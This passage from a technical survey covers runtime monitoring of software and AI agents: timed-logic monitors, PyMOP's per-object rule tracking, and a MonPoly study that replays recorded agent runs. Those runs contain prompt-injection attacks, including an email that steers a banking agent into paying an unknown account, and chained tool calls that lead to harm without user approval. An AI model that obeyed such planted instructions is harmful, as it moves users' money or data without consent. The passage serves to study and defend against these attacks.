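To evaluate the bounded part, the monitor computes how far into the past and future events can affect the formula's truth value. For q, this is 0 seconds back and 300 seconds ahead. The monitor then keeps an array that slides along the trace, with one column per event in that span. One row holds the timestamps, and each other row holds the truth values of one subformula. With 100 alerts and 100 checks a second, k is 200 and the array needs 60,001 columns. At eight bytes each, the timestamps take up about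 half a megabyte, which is negligible for a server but may be too much for a small embedded device. An agent that makes one call every few seconds would need about a hundred columns.

The monitor fills in each entry only once, often before the window ends. For example, "F[≤ 300 s] ack" becomes true at an alert as soon as an acknowledgement arrives. On average, the work per event is proportional to the length of the formula. Two finite automata read the resulting values of q, one to detect satisfaction and the other to detect violation. Their size can be doubly exponential, but only in the length of the backbone, which is very short here.

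The automata read these values in the order of the events, which can delay a verdict. Suppose one formula combines the deadline rule with a ban on deletions. If the agent deletes something 10 seconds after an alert, the automata can't process the deletion until an acknowledgement arrives or the 300 seconds are over. A gate can't wait that long, so a team should monitor the ban separately.

Other MTL formulas need rewriting first. The difficulty is an operator without an upper limit that also has a time condition, or that sits inside a bounded operator. One rule of Ho and colleagues deals with windows that start late and never end. Applied to "an acknowledgement comes more than 300 seconds from now", it gives

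F[> 300 s] ack = F ack ∧ G[≤ 300 s] F ack

where F and G refer only to events after the current one. The right-hand side means that an acknowledgement lies ahead now, and that one still lies ahead at every event in the next 300 seconds. The last of those events can only be followed by an acknowledgement outside the window. This leaves an unbounded F inside a bounded G, and further rules move such operators outwards until the formula has the required shape. For this to work with every formula, Ho and colleagues extend MTL with more general versions of "until" and "since".

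The price is late detection of some violations. The monitor reports only informative prefixes, those that contain a full explanation of the verdict. Ho and colleagues give an example that can be read as a rule about a heartbeat signal:

F G ¬beat ∧ G(beat → F[< 3 s] beat)

One rule requires the beats to stop for good eventually, but also requires each beat to be followed by another within three seconds. A single beat makes the rule impossible to satisfy, because the beats could then never stop. The monitor nevertheless reports nothing while beats arrive every two seconds, and reports a violation only when the next beat fails to arrive in time. If the author replaces F G ¬beat with G ¬beat, the meaning of the whole rule stays the same, but the monitor reports a violation at the first beat. The rewriting itself never changes which prefixes are informative. The TLTL monitor, by contrast, reports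 every violation at the earliest event that makes it certain.

### Which timed rules are worth monitoring

For LTL, a program can check whether a rule is monitorable by searching the compiled machine. In 2025, Grosen and colleagues found that this is also possible with real-valued time if a deterministic timed automaton describes the rule, but that no algorithm can do it for nondeterministic ones in general. A deterministic automaton follows a single run on each trace, so changing only which runs count as accepting turns it into an automaton for the negation. The program can then search the same states for both final verdicts. If there is only a nondeterministic automaton for the rule, and none for its negation, no algorithm can even compute the verdicts in general. The monitor of Bauer and colleagues avoids this problem because it starts from a formula, which is easy to negate.

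The deadline rule has a simple deterministic automaton with one clock, which starts at the first open alert. The rule is monitorable because it is a safety rule.

Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition. They call a rule violation-monitorable if some monitor eventually reports every run that breaks it, without false alarms, and satisfaction-monitorable if the same holds for runs that obey it. The deadline rule is violation-monitorable but not satisfaction-monitorable. The stricter definition excludes some rules that pass the usual test. One of their examples, with alerts and acknowledgements as the events, is

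G(alert → F[2–5 s] (ack ∧ F alert))

Suppose a rule requires an acknowledgement two to five seconds after each alert, and another alert at some point after that acknowledgement. The rule is monitorable in the usual sense, because at any point a new alert could go unacknowledged and violate it. But if the agent acknowledges one alert on time and then sends only further acknowledgements forever, the run breaks the rule and no finite part of it shows the violation, because another alert could always come.

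For MTL, Amara and colleagues give a test that needs only the text of the formula. The author rewrites every temporal operator as "until" and ignores those with an upper time limit, as well as those that merely express "next". For each remaining "until", the author counts the negations it stands under:

- If every count is odd, the rule is violation-monitorable.
- If every count is even, it is satisfaction-monitorable.
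- If no "until" remains, it is both.

"Always" can be written as a negated "until", and "eventually" as an "until" without negation. In the deadline rule, only the outer G remains, under one negation, so a monitor can catch every violation. Without the 300-second limit, the inner F also remains, under two negations, and the rule fails the test, as R3 should. Failing the test doesn't prove that a rule is unmonitorable, because Amara and colleagues don't claim that their classes contain every monitorable MTL formula. The test takes a minute by hand and involves no automata, so a rule's author can use it while deciding where the rule needs a deadline.

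## PyMOP and rules tracked separately for each object

R5 allows a deletion only if someone has approved deleting the same object. A single machine for all files can't check this, because approval to delete file A would also permit deleting file B. A fixed list of objects, like the Android monitor's list of apps, doesn't work either, because the agent creates new files during the run. A monitor for R5 therefore has to create new machines as new objects appear.

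PyMOP, a monitoring system for Python programs, tracks rules separately for each object. Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, present it as the first Python member of a family of tools that includes JavaMOP for Java. PyMOP plugs into pytest, a popular Python testing framework. While a project's tests run, it checks whether the project uses Python and its libraries correctly. The theory behind tracking rules per object comes from Roşu and Chen (2012), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*.

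### Slicing a trace by object

A parametric event consists of an event name and a binding, which assigns objects to some of the rule's variables. In approve(A), the name is *approve* and the binding assigns file A to the variable o. A binding can also be empty. For example, if the manager revokes all approvals at once, the event applies to every file, so its binding contains no specific file.

The trace slice for a binding θ keeps the events that concern θ and drops the objects' names. Roşu and Chen define it one event at a time, starting with an empty slice for the empty trace. When an event e with binding θ′ arrives, e is added to the slice for θ if θ′ ⊑ θ, meaning that θ assigns the same object as θ′ to every variable that θ′ covers. Otherwise, the slice stays the same. An ordinary machine can read the slice because it contains only event names.

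One of PyMOP's rules concerns the Python function os.access, which reports whether the user may open a file. Python's documentation warns against calling it just before *open*, because an attacker can swap the file between the two calls. Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2026), in *PyMOP*, give a machine for this rule, shown here with two equivalent states merged:

| Current state | access | open |
|---|---|---|
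| Unchecked | Checked | Unchecked |
| Checked | Checked | Violation |
| Violation | Checked | Violation |

The machine can leave the *violation* state here, so it can report the same mistake again later in the run. The following example has six events on two files, and the first four events come from an example in the 2025 paper.

| Step | Event | One machine for both files | Machine for A | Machine for B |
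|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | access(B) | Checked | – | Checked |
| 2 | open(A) | Violation | Unchecked | Checked |
| 3 | access(B) | Checked | Unchecked | Checked |
| 4 | access(A) | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 5 | open(B) | Violation | Checked | Violation |
| 6 | access(A) | Checked | Checked | Violation |

The slice for A is "open, access, access", which is harmless, and the slice for B is "access, access, open", which breaks the rule at step 5. The single machine also raises a false alarm at step 2, because it treats the check of B as a check of A. Under R5, the same error makes the machine miss violations instead, because in that rule the earlier event permits the later one.

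PyMOP found a real case in mycli, a command-line program for MySQL databases, in a function that reads passwords from a file. The developers accepted a fix that opens the file directly and handles any error. In another project, one function checked the file and another opened it, so a tool that analyses one function at a time would miss the connection.

Slicing requires "for every object" to come before the rest of the rule. R5 has it inside "always", but the two can be swapped without changing the meaning. Moving "some manager" to the front would change the meaning of a rule such as "each deletion needs the approval of some manager who has not left since", because different deletions may rely on different managers. Such rules need a logic that allows quantifiers inside formulas, which MonPoly supports.

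### How an event finds its machines

Finding the right machine is easy when every event names one file, but harder when a rule connects two objects and some events name only one of them. Suppose the operations agent searches a database table, gets a list of matching records and later uses the list to delete them. If the table has changed since the search, the list is out of date, so the rule forbids using it. The events are search(t, l), change(t) and use(l), and only the search event links a list to its table. Roşu and Chen discuss the same pattern for Java collections and the iterators that step through them, and PyMOP includes a version for Python dictionaries.

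Their simpler online algorithm, called B, stores a table with one entry for each binding and the current state of its machine. At the start, it contains only the empty binding, in the starting state. When an event arrives, the algorithm does the following:

1. It combines the event's binding with every stored binding that is compatible with it, meaning that the two don't assign different objects to the same variable.
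2. For each combination, it finds the largest stored binding contained in it and takes that binding's state.
3. It advances the state by the event and stores the result under the combination.

Take one table T and two lists, L1 and L2:

| Event | Entries updated | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|
| search(T, L1) | (T, L1) | (T, L1) |
| use(L1) | (L1), (T, L1) | (L1) |
| search(T, L2) | (T, L2) | (T, L2) |
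| change(T) | (T), (T, L1), (T, L2) | (T) |
| use(L1) | (L1), (T, L1) | none |

The machine for (T, L1) has read "search, use, change, use" and reports a violation. The machine for (T, L2) has read "search, change", which is allowed as long as the agent doesn't use L2 later.

The second step matters when an entry is new. Suppose the manager approves all deletions in the workspace, without naming a file, and the agent then deletes file C, which had not appeared in any earlier event. The algorithm creates the entry for C by copying the state stored for the empty binding, which already includes the general approval. A fresh machine would start without that approval and report a violation.

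Algorithm B searches its whole table at every event, which gets slow as the table grows. Algorithm C adds an index that lists, for each binding, the larger bindings stored so far. After change(T) has occurred once, the monitor can use the index to find the machines for (T), (T, L1) and (T, L2) directly at the next change to T. It looks for new combinations only when an event's binding isn't in the table yet.

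### When to create a machine

The number of machines can grow much faster than the number of objects. If 100 tables change and the agent uses 1,000 lists, algorithm B creates 100,000 entries, one for every pair of a table and a list. Only 1,000 of them can matter, because each list came from one table. A rule with a third variable multiplies the number again.

For a rule with a fixed number k of variables, there can be at most (n + 1)^k bindings after n events, because each variable is either unassigned or has one of at most n objects. This bound is polynomial in the length of the trace. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (Reger, 2017) gives exponential growth as the worst case, which is too pessimistic for such a rule, but adds that real traces usually stay far below the worst case.

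One remedy is to let the rule's author specify creation events, the only events that can create machines. If *search* is the only one, changing a table that nobody has searched creates no machine. PyMOP calls this version C+. PyMOP's most complex algorithm, D, works out from the rule which machines could be useful. For each event, it determines which variables earlier events must have bound for the slice to still be able to reach a verdict. Every violation of the list rule begins with a search, so a *use* event can lead to a verdict only if both variables are already bound. D therefore creates no machine for a list of unknown origin.

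A poor choice of creation event can make a monitor miss violations. R5 forbids deleting a file that nobody has approved. If only *approve* created a machine, the monitor would have no machine for such a file and would ignore its deletion, so *delete* has to create one too.

No algorithm can keep the memory for R5 constant. Roşu and Chen argue this for a similar case, a server that must authenticate each key before using it. Without information about the program, any monitor has to keep a record of every authenticated key, because the next event could use any of them. Likewise, a monitor for R5 has to keep a record of every approved file, so it can't be trace-length independent.

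### When to discard one

A monitor can discard a machine that can no longer reach a verdict. Every violation of the list rule ends with a use of the list, so once the program holds no reference to L1 and the garbage collector frees it, the machine for (T, L1) is useless even if T still exists. If T disappears first, whether the monitor can discard the machine depends on the machine's state, as Reger explains for iterators. No violation is possible if T disappeared before it changed, but if T had already changed, the monitor has to keep the machine because the next use of L1 would still break the rule.

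PyMOP makes this check whenever a machine receives an event. It uses the rule to determine which events the machine still needs, and discards the machine if the objects for those events are gone. Roşu and Chen show how much early disposal can matter in Java. One run of the bloat benchmark created 941,466 iterators, with at most 19,605 existing at once. The version of JavaMOP they tested kept a machine until all its objects were gone. For the iterator rule, it added 569% to the running time and used up to 147 MB of memory, compared with 5 MB for the unmonitored program. RV, a commercial successor that discards machines early and has faster data structures, added 251% and used 79 MB.

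The end of an object's life can also let a monitor decide a rule that no finite trace could otherwise decide. One example is "every opened file is eventually closed", which has the same form as R3. Once a program loses its last reference to an open file object, it can no longer close the file through that object. Reger therefore proposes adding a "garbage" event to the state machine, so that losing an open file would immediately violate the rule. He had not yet implemented the idea.

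An agent's log usually identifies files by name, so the monitor cannot use garbage collection to detect when an object is gone. Names can also be reused. Reger reports encountering this with logged Java objects, when a new object got the identifier of an old one. Under R5, if the agent deletes report.csv with approval and then creates a new file with the same name, the old approval would also cover the new file, unless the monitor treats the deletion as the end of the object and starts a new machine.

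### Nested calls and richer patterns

Each machine in these examples has a fixed number of states, so it can't check rules about nesting to any depth. Suppose an agent can hand work to a subagent, which can hand part of it to another, and so on without limit. Each agent must release the locks it acquires before it finishes. A finite-state machine can't even check that every "end" has a matching "begin". With N states, it must be in the same state after two different numbers of "begin" events between 0 and N, say two and five. If three "end" events follow, the third is an error after two "begin" events but correct after five, and the machine gives the same verdict in both cases.

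A counter of open tasks would solve this simpler problem, but not the one about locks. In the trace "begin, acquire, end, release", each kind of event balances out, yet the agent finished before releasing the lock. The monitor needs a stack, which records what is open and in what order. It adds an entry at each "begin" or "acquire", and at each "end" or "release" it checks that the newest entry matches. Here it finds "acquire" on top when "end" arrives and reports a violation. Roşu and Chen write the corresponding rule for functions and locks as a context-free grammar:

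S → S begin S end | S acquire S release | ε

where ε is the empty sequence. The monitor reports a violation as soon as no continuation of the slice fits the grammar. Slicing still gives each lock its own monitor, and the "begin" and "end" events go to all of them because they name no lock.

If at most ten tasks and locks could be open at once, a finite-state machine would again be enough, but it would need 2,047 states for the possible stacks, plus one for violations. A monitor with a stack would store at most ten entries.

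Slicing only distributes events, so the machines that receive them can be of any kind. PyMOP accepts rules in future-time LTL, past-time LTL, regular expressions, finite-state machines and context-free grammars. JavaMOP also accepts a past-time logic that can skip over finished procedure calls. This logic can express, for example, that a client and a resource must both have authenticated since the current procedure began. JavaMOP's monitors can also keep variables, so a monitor could compute the success rate of each action instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

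### Speed of the four algorithms

Shen and colleagues evaluated PyMOP in 2025 on 290,133 unit tests from 1,463 GitHub projects. They wrote 73 rules by searching documentation for words such as "must" and "should" and formalising the suitable sentences. Of these rules, 55 concern Python itself and 18 concern libraries, and only 12 relate several types of object. Algorithm D was the only one to finish on every project within four hours and 15 GB of memory. All four online algorithms finished on 1,437 projects:

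| | B | C | C+ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean slowdown | 34.0× | 17.2× | 16.7× | 12.3× |
| Median slowdown | 9.1× | 6.6× | 6.6× | 5.8× |
| Largest slowdown | 5,500× | 879× | 880× | 849× |
| Projects where it was fastest | 5 | 141 | 295 | 996 |

Where D was fastest, its lead averaged 58.5 seconds, but the median lead was under one second. In 849 projects, the times for B, C and D were within two seconds of each other. The choice of algorithm therefore matters mainly for a minority of projects with heavy monitoring. On 68 of the most demanding projects, an offline algorithm that stores the slices themselves had a mean slowdown of 95×, compared with 11× for D.

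Disposing of monitors early made little difference. On 1,290 of 1,363 projects, it changed the time by less than half a second, and it sped up only 34 of the other 73. Shen and colleagues expect it to matter more as they add rules about several objects, as it did for the Java iterators.

### Memory, other tools and the sources of cost

The 2026 paper also measured memory, using 81 rules and 48,090 tests from 839 projects.

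| Compared with running the tests alone | Project code only | With libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slowdown | 26× | 180× |
| Largest slowdown | 2,218× | 17,978× |
| Mean extra time | 47 s | 5.7 min |
| Mean memory increase | 5.7× (0.21 GB) | 8.7× (0.39 GB) |
| Largest memory increase | 28× (1.52 GB) | 184× (11.71 GB) |

These slowdowns are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the projects, the rules and the default method of instrumentation (altering a program so that it sends events to the monitor) changed. PyMOP can replace a function with a wrapper while the program runs, or rewrite the program's source code before it runs. In 2025, rewriting took about 16 times as long as the best wrapper method and found fewer violations (4,932 versus 5,813). The 2026 paper still makes rewriting the default, on the grounds that wrappers miss many events.

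Shen and colleagues then compared PyMOP with DynaPyt and DyLin, two tools that analyse running Python programs with hand-written checkers. The comparison covers 26 rules and the 483 projects on which all three tools worked. Times are totals, and memory is an average per project.

| | Instrumentation (h) | Total time (h) | Memory (MB) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | – | 0.24 | 45 | – |
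| PyMOP | 0.43 | 1.19 | 178 | 37 |
| DynaPyt | 1.33 | 4.70 | 56 | 28 |
| DyLin | 1.32 | 3.90 | 58 | 27 |
| PyMOP with libraries | 1.42 | 4.20 | 212 | 128 |
| DynaPyt with libraries | 263.53 | 274.94 | 77 | 50 |

PyMOP was the fastest in both settings. It was also the fastest in an earlier comparison on 840 projects and 22 rules, where it took about 2.5 hours and each of the other tools took over 10. The 2026 paper describes PyMOP's extra memory use as small, but the table shows about three times as much as the other tools use. PyMOP also missed nine violations in library code that ran before it was attached.

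Without libraries, PyMOP added 0.95 hours to the tests, including 0.43 hours for instrumentation. Most of the rest was probably spent creating and finding monitors, because advancing a small state machine by one step takes little work. In the 2025 study, PyMOP created 5.7 million monitors for 18.3 million events, or about one for every three events. Shen and colleagues attribute the memory use mainly to the number of monitors and the data structures that index them.

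An agent's monitor would avoid much of this overhead because tool calls usually pass through one piece of software that can report them, so nobody has to rewrite the tools. R5 needs one small state machine per file, and even a thousand files would take little memory. Rules about pairs of objects need more care, because without creation events a long run could produce a state machine for every pair.

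### Bugs and false alarms

In 2025, Shen and colleagues inspected 240 distinct violations by hand, which took about 200 hours, including repairs and reports. They classified 121 as bugs and 103 as false alarms, and could not settle the other 16. They reported 93 of the bugs, of which developers confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. By 2026 the totals had risen to 156 reported bugs and 84 confirmed or fixed.

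Many of these bugs are minor. Of the 93 reports, 37 concern programs that look for an item in a list where a set would be faster, and 20 concern random number generators without a fixed seed. But PyMOP also found four bugs in the Python interpreter, and the interpreter's developers have fixed one of them.

Some false alarms arose because PyMOP couldn't observe every relevant call, such as a library's access to a file. Others came from rules that were too strict or didn't fit the program. Requiring a fixed seed, for example, makes a program's results reproducible, but some programs don't need that. In these cases the monitor applied the rule correctly, so a faster or more precise algorithm would have raised the same alarm.

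## Replaying recorded agent attacks through MonPoly

PyMOP raised some false alarms because it could not observe every relevant call, and records of AI agents have much larger gaps. Kekatos and colleagues used an existing monitor called MonPoly to apply formal rules to other researchers' published collections of recorded agent runs, most of them containing attacks. They ran no agent or language model, so their study measures which runs a monitor would have flagged, but not what an agent would do after a gate blocked one of its calls. Five general rules flagged about 70% of the successful attacks in the largest collection, but also 29% of the harmless runs.

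### Metric first-order temporal logic

MonPoly's rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which combines the time limits of R4 with the "for every object" of R5. Each position in a trace has a timestamp and a finite set of events with data values, such as approve(A). Whether a formula is true depends on the position i, its timestamp τᵢ and the values assigned to the variables:

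- approve(o) is true at i if the events at i include an approval of the object assigned to o;
- ∃x φ is true if φ is true for at least one value of x;
- φ since[I] ψ is true at i if ψ was true at some position j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ in the interval I, and φ has been true at every position after j up to and including i.

As before, "once[I] ψ" is short for true since[I] ψ, and the future operators mirror the past ones. The operations agent's company can now require a recent approval for the same object:

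G ∀o (delete(o) → once[≤ 10 min] approve(o))

MFOTL can also express the rule about managers that was beyond trace slicing, under which each deletion needs the approval of some manager who has not left since:

G ∀o (delete(o) → ∃m (¬leave(m) since approve(m, o)))

### Evaluating a rule with stored tables

MonPoly treats a rule much as a database treats a query. It negates the part after "always" and searches for values that make the negation true, as Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu explain in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (2017). For the first rule above, it looks for objects that satisfy

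delete(o) ∧ ¬once[≤ 10 min] approve(o)

so an alarm also names the object that the agent should not have deleted. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, give the steps for a rule of this form. The monitor stores a table of pairs, each with an object and the time of its latest approval, and at each position it does the following:

1. It removes pairs that are more than 10 minutes old, and pairs for objects that have just received a new approval.
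2. It adds a pair for every approval at the current position.
3. It collects the objects that the agent is deleting now.
4. It takes away those that have a pair in the table. Any that remain are violations.

| Time | Events | Approvals stored afterwards | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | approve(A) | A 9:00 | none |
| 9:04 | approve(B) | A 9:00, B 9:04 | none |
| 9:08 | approve(A) | A 9:08, B 9:04 | none |
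| 9:12 | delete(A), delete(C) | A 9:08, B 9:04 | C |
| 9:15 | delete(B) | A 9:08 | B |

For the manager rule, each table entry pairs a manager with an object. When a manager leaves, the monitor removes all of that manager's pairs. If Ann and Ben both approve deleting file A and Ann then leaves, Ben's pair remains and the deletion is still allowed.

Step 4 subtracts one finite set from another, and the order matters. The monitor can't store the set of objects *without* a recent approval, because it includes every name that has never occurred and is therefore infinite. MonPoly checks each formula before it starts and rejects those that would need such a set. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu give the example of a rule requiring a manager to approve every published report within six days. If the manager is a free variable, MonPoly rejects the rule, because no particular manager is to blame for a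 missing approval and infinitely many names would fit. Whoever writes the rule has to include "some manager" explicitly.

The same check rejects "eventually" without a time limit, which rules out R3. If the limit is finite, as with the six days, MonPoly evaluates a report only after reading the relevant part of the log. It can therefore flag a violation later than necessary, but it still flags every violation.

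MonPoly can also count and add. One of its example rules forbids a customer from withdrawing more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her total of $12,000. MonPoly's tables are sets, which contain no duplicates, so the rule has to attach the position in the trace to each withdrawal. Otherwise, Alice's two withdrawals would become a single row and the sum would be $6,000.

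### Rules that force memory to grow

The table for the 10-minute rule contains at most one pair for every object approved in the last 10 minutes. Without the time limit, it would keep growing, as it must in any monitor for R5. Basin and colleagues note that a monitor for "once p(x)" needs, in the worst case, memory proportional to the size of the trace so far. Long windows can also take a lot of memory and time. Ulus attributes MonPoly's slowness in one of his benchmarks to its storing every matching event in the window.

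A better algorithm can't always avoid this growth. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* discusses a rule that requires a monitor to store every value from one kind of event until a matching event arrives. For the operations agent, this would mean storing each opened ticket until someone closed it. If tickets are closed late or never, memory use grows whichever monitor is used. In the paper's experiments, the memory use of both monitors grew on this rule. Every LTL rule has a trace-length independent monitor, but for first-order rules the growth can come from the rule itself. The paper leaves open whether a program could recognise such rules in advance.

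The same paper also proves that no monitor for its first-order logic can report every violation at the earliest possible event. That would require an algorithm that decides, for every rule, whether a prefix already makes a violation certain. Such an algorithm exists for LTL but not for this logic. For example, a rule of the form X φ constrains only what comes after the first event. The first event therefore makes a violation certain exactly when nothing that follows could satisfy φ, and whether a first-order formula can be satisfied is undecidable in general.

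### DejaVu and VeriMon

Kekatos and colleagues used two other monitors as cross-checks. *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, presents one of them, DejaVu, which handles past-time rules and stores sets of values differently. DejaVu numbers values in order of first occurrence, so files A, B and C become 000, 001 and 010 in three bits. A set of files is then a yes/no function of the bits. For example, {A, C} is the function "the first and last bits are both 0". DejaVu stores each function as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that merges identical parts and is often very small.

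DejaVu forms the complement of a set just by swapping the diagram's "yes" and "no" endpoints. The complement includes values that have not occurred yet, because DejaVu reserves numbers for them in advance. DejaVu therefore doesn't need MonPoly's restrictions on "not". It updates from one event to the next in the same way as Havelund and Roşu's algorithm for past-time LTL, with a set of values in place of each bit. The diagrams can still grow with the number of values, and *BDDs on the run* adds a method for discarding values that can no longer affect the verdict.

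VeriMon is an MFOTL monitor with a machine-checked correctness proof. In *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider and Traytel (2019) verified a simplified variant of MonPoly's algorithm in Isabelle/HOL. The team then extracted a program from the proof and looked for errors in other monitors by comparing their output with the program's.

### Four collections of recorded runs

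AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. Its four task suites cover banking, travel, office work and the messaging app Slack. Its published files contain about 36,700 runs, each labelled by whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

STAC consists of 483 recorded attacks in which each call looks harmless on its own but the whole chain causes harm. Each recording stops before the last, harmful call, which STAC lists separately. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, 301 labelled unsafe and 270 safe. The fourth collection, τ-bench, contains no attacks. It tests whether agents can serve airline and retail customers while following company policy, and Kekatos and colleagues used 1,980 of its runs for comparison.

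Their main results on AgentDojo come from runs with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Of these, 6,680 runs included an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them. Only 123 runs were benign, because each user task occurs once without an attack.

### Five generic rules

Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval before a certain kind of risky action. The first, for example, is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → once approved(a))

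A script assigns tools to the five kinds by searching their names for words such as "delete" or "transfer". It recognises approvals in the same way, by words such as "confirm" and "consent". The table shows how often each rule fired on GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs.

| Approval required before | Example words | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel, purge | 15.9% | 4.1% |
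| Removing a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | transfer, pay, book | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send email, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating or configuring something | set, execute, install | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| At least one of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The second rule never fired because AgentDojo has no tools for removing protections.

In the STAC log, the variable a is only the chain number. Any approval in a chain therefore covers every later action in that chain, whatever the approval was for, so the rules are as weak as R1. They also don't need MonPoly's tables, because one bit per chain can record whether an approval has occurred.

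Matching words in names also caused errors. The list of approval words originally contained "ack", for "acknowledge", which is also part of "slack". Inviting a user to Slack or removing one therefore counted as an approval and silenced the rules for the rest of the run. This affected 595 calls. The script also counted looking up past transactions as making a payment. Kekatos and colleagues corrected both errors after seeing the first results, which raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

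They also classified 54 tools by hand, and the script gave 47 of them the same label. With the hand labels, the rules flagged 79.9% of successful attacks and 43.9% of benign runs. They argue that using the script's labels is therefore not an optimistic choice, since the more accurate hand labels detect more attacks. But the hand labels raise detection by only a seventh and the false-alarm rate by half, so they make the rules worse at separating attacks from ordinary work.

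### What the rules flagged

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs, ten of which are successful attacks. At the AgentDojo rates, the five rules would flag seven of the attacks and about 290 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore suggest using the rules to choose which runs a person should review, rather than as a gate. The share of harmless runs flagged is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 22.0% to 37.8%. Across the 22 models whose undefended runs AgentDojo publishes, the rules flag between 48.4% and 91.7% of attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

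The four suites differ even more:

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules flag most attack runs and most benign runs, because ordinary banking tasks also move money. They separate the two much better in Slack, where they flag attacks about four times as often as benign runs.

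On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful call in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and the team's own script all flagged the same 347, which is good evidence that the monitors evaluate the rules correctly. Their agreement doesn't show whether tool calls were translated into events correctly, because all four read the same translated log. STAC contains only attacks, so the results don't include a false alarm rate.

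Kekatos and colleagues report that the other 136 chains end in an action outside the five kinds, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar. That can't be true of all 136, because one of them, the chain with the call confirm_for_deletion, ends in a deletion.

On R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as a privacy leak or bad advice, and have the same sequence of calls as a safe record, so no rule about call order can catch them. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that such rules need to be combined with a check on what the text means. About 29% of STAC's cases also depend on content.

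A gate has to raise the alarm no later than the harmful call. The AgentDojo and STAC attacks divide as follows:

| First alarm | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
| At that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

STAC's figures add up to 354 flagged chains instead of 347 because in seven chains the rules fired at an earlier call but not at the last one. When an alarm on AgentDojo came early, the median lead was one call. The user's own task, which is also part of an attacked run, probably triggered some of these early alarms, because the rules fire on legitimate transfers as well as fraudulent ones.

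The monitoring overhead was negligible. MonPoly processed between 52,000 and 800,000 events a second, depending on the log, and used 8 to 14 MB of memory.

### Why the rules only recognised risky actions

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. In all of them, "once approved(a)" is false at every position, so the first rule becomes

G ∀a ¬destructive(a)

which forbids every destructive action. This rule doesn't depend on history, and a filter that looks for the same words in each call would give the same verdicts without any temporal logic. The results on AgentDojo therefore show how often attacks and ordinary tasks use risky tools. They say very little about how well a monitor would do with a proper record of approvals.

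The 577 missed attacks therefore contain no call that the script classified as risky. With these rules, the only way to catch more attacks is to classify more tools as risky, which also flags more ordinary work.

### Requiring a known payee

Some rules can use history that the records do contain. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the past transactions include the supplier's account. In the attacked run, an email tells the agent to "pay the March difference" to an account that appears nowhere in the transactions. The two payments differ only in the account number, which doesn't show whether the payee is genuine. The earlier lookup does help, so the refined rule is

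G ∀p (transfer(p) → once known_payee(p))

where a payee counts as known if the account has already appeared as a sender or recipient in account data. A similar rule for office work allows an email only to an address that has appeared in a contact or participant list.

| GPT-4o runs | Any transfer or export | Only unknown payees or recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, benign runs flagged | 44.0% (11 of 25) | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
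| Banking, successful attacks flagged | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Office work, benign runs flagged | 15.2% (7 of 46) | 10.9% (5 of 46) |
| Office work, successful attacks flagged | 42.5% | 39.2% |

In banking, the condition on payees cut GPT-4o's false alarm rate from 44.0% to 24.0%, a difference of only five runs, and lost about an eighth of the detections. Across 22 models, the false alarm rate fell for 20 and stayed the same for two. The median fall was 8 percentage points, well below GPT-4o's 20.

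The paper also pools 700 benign banking runs, in which the condition removed 75 alarms and added none, and reports an extremely small p-value. This test adds little evidence because the refined rule can fire only where the generic rule fires, so it could not have added an alarm, and because the 700 runs repeat the same few tasks with different models and defences.

The two refined rules also make only a modest difference to the results of the whole rule set. When they replaced the generic rules on money and exports, the share of benign runs flagged across all four suites fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%. Many benign runs still set off one of the other rules.

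A rule about known payees also flags the first payment to any new supplier. Kekatos and colleagues propose that the user explicitly confirm each new payee, and that each approval name the exact payee and amount. They could not test either idea because the records lack the necessary data. A monitor is also unreliable if the records it relies on come from an unreliable source.

The rule about payees has the same form as R5, so a monitor based on slicing could check it too. An earlier system, Maris, already uses MFOTL inside running agents, calling MonPoly to enforce privacy policies, but its developers tested it on three applications of their own with 20 artificial queries each.

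### Missing approvals and timestamps

AgentDojo runs could not have included approvals. The user would have to approve an action after the agent proposed it, but each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task before the agent starts work. None of AgentDojo's 68 tools prompts the user for approval either.

STAC's runs have several user messages, so users can approve actions during a run. Searching tool names finds approvals in 6 of 483 chains, and searching the users' words for clear permission finds them in 39. The permission comes before the harmful call in only three chains. STAC's attacks work by getting the agent to take the last step without going back to the user.

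The runs in τ-bench are very different, because its policy requires the agent to ask the user before it changes anything:

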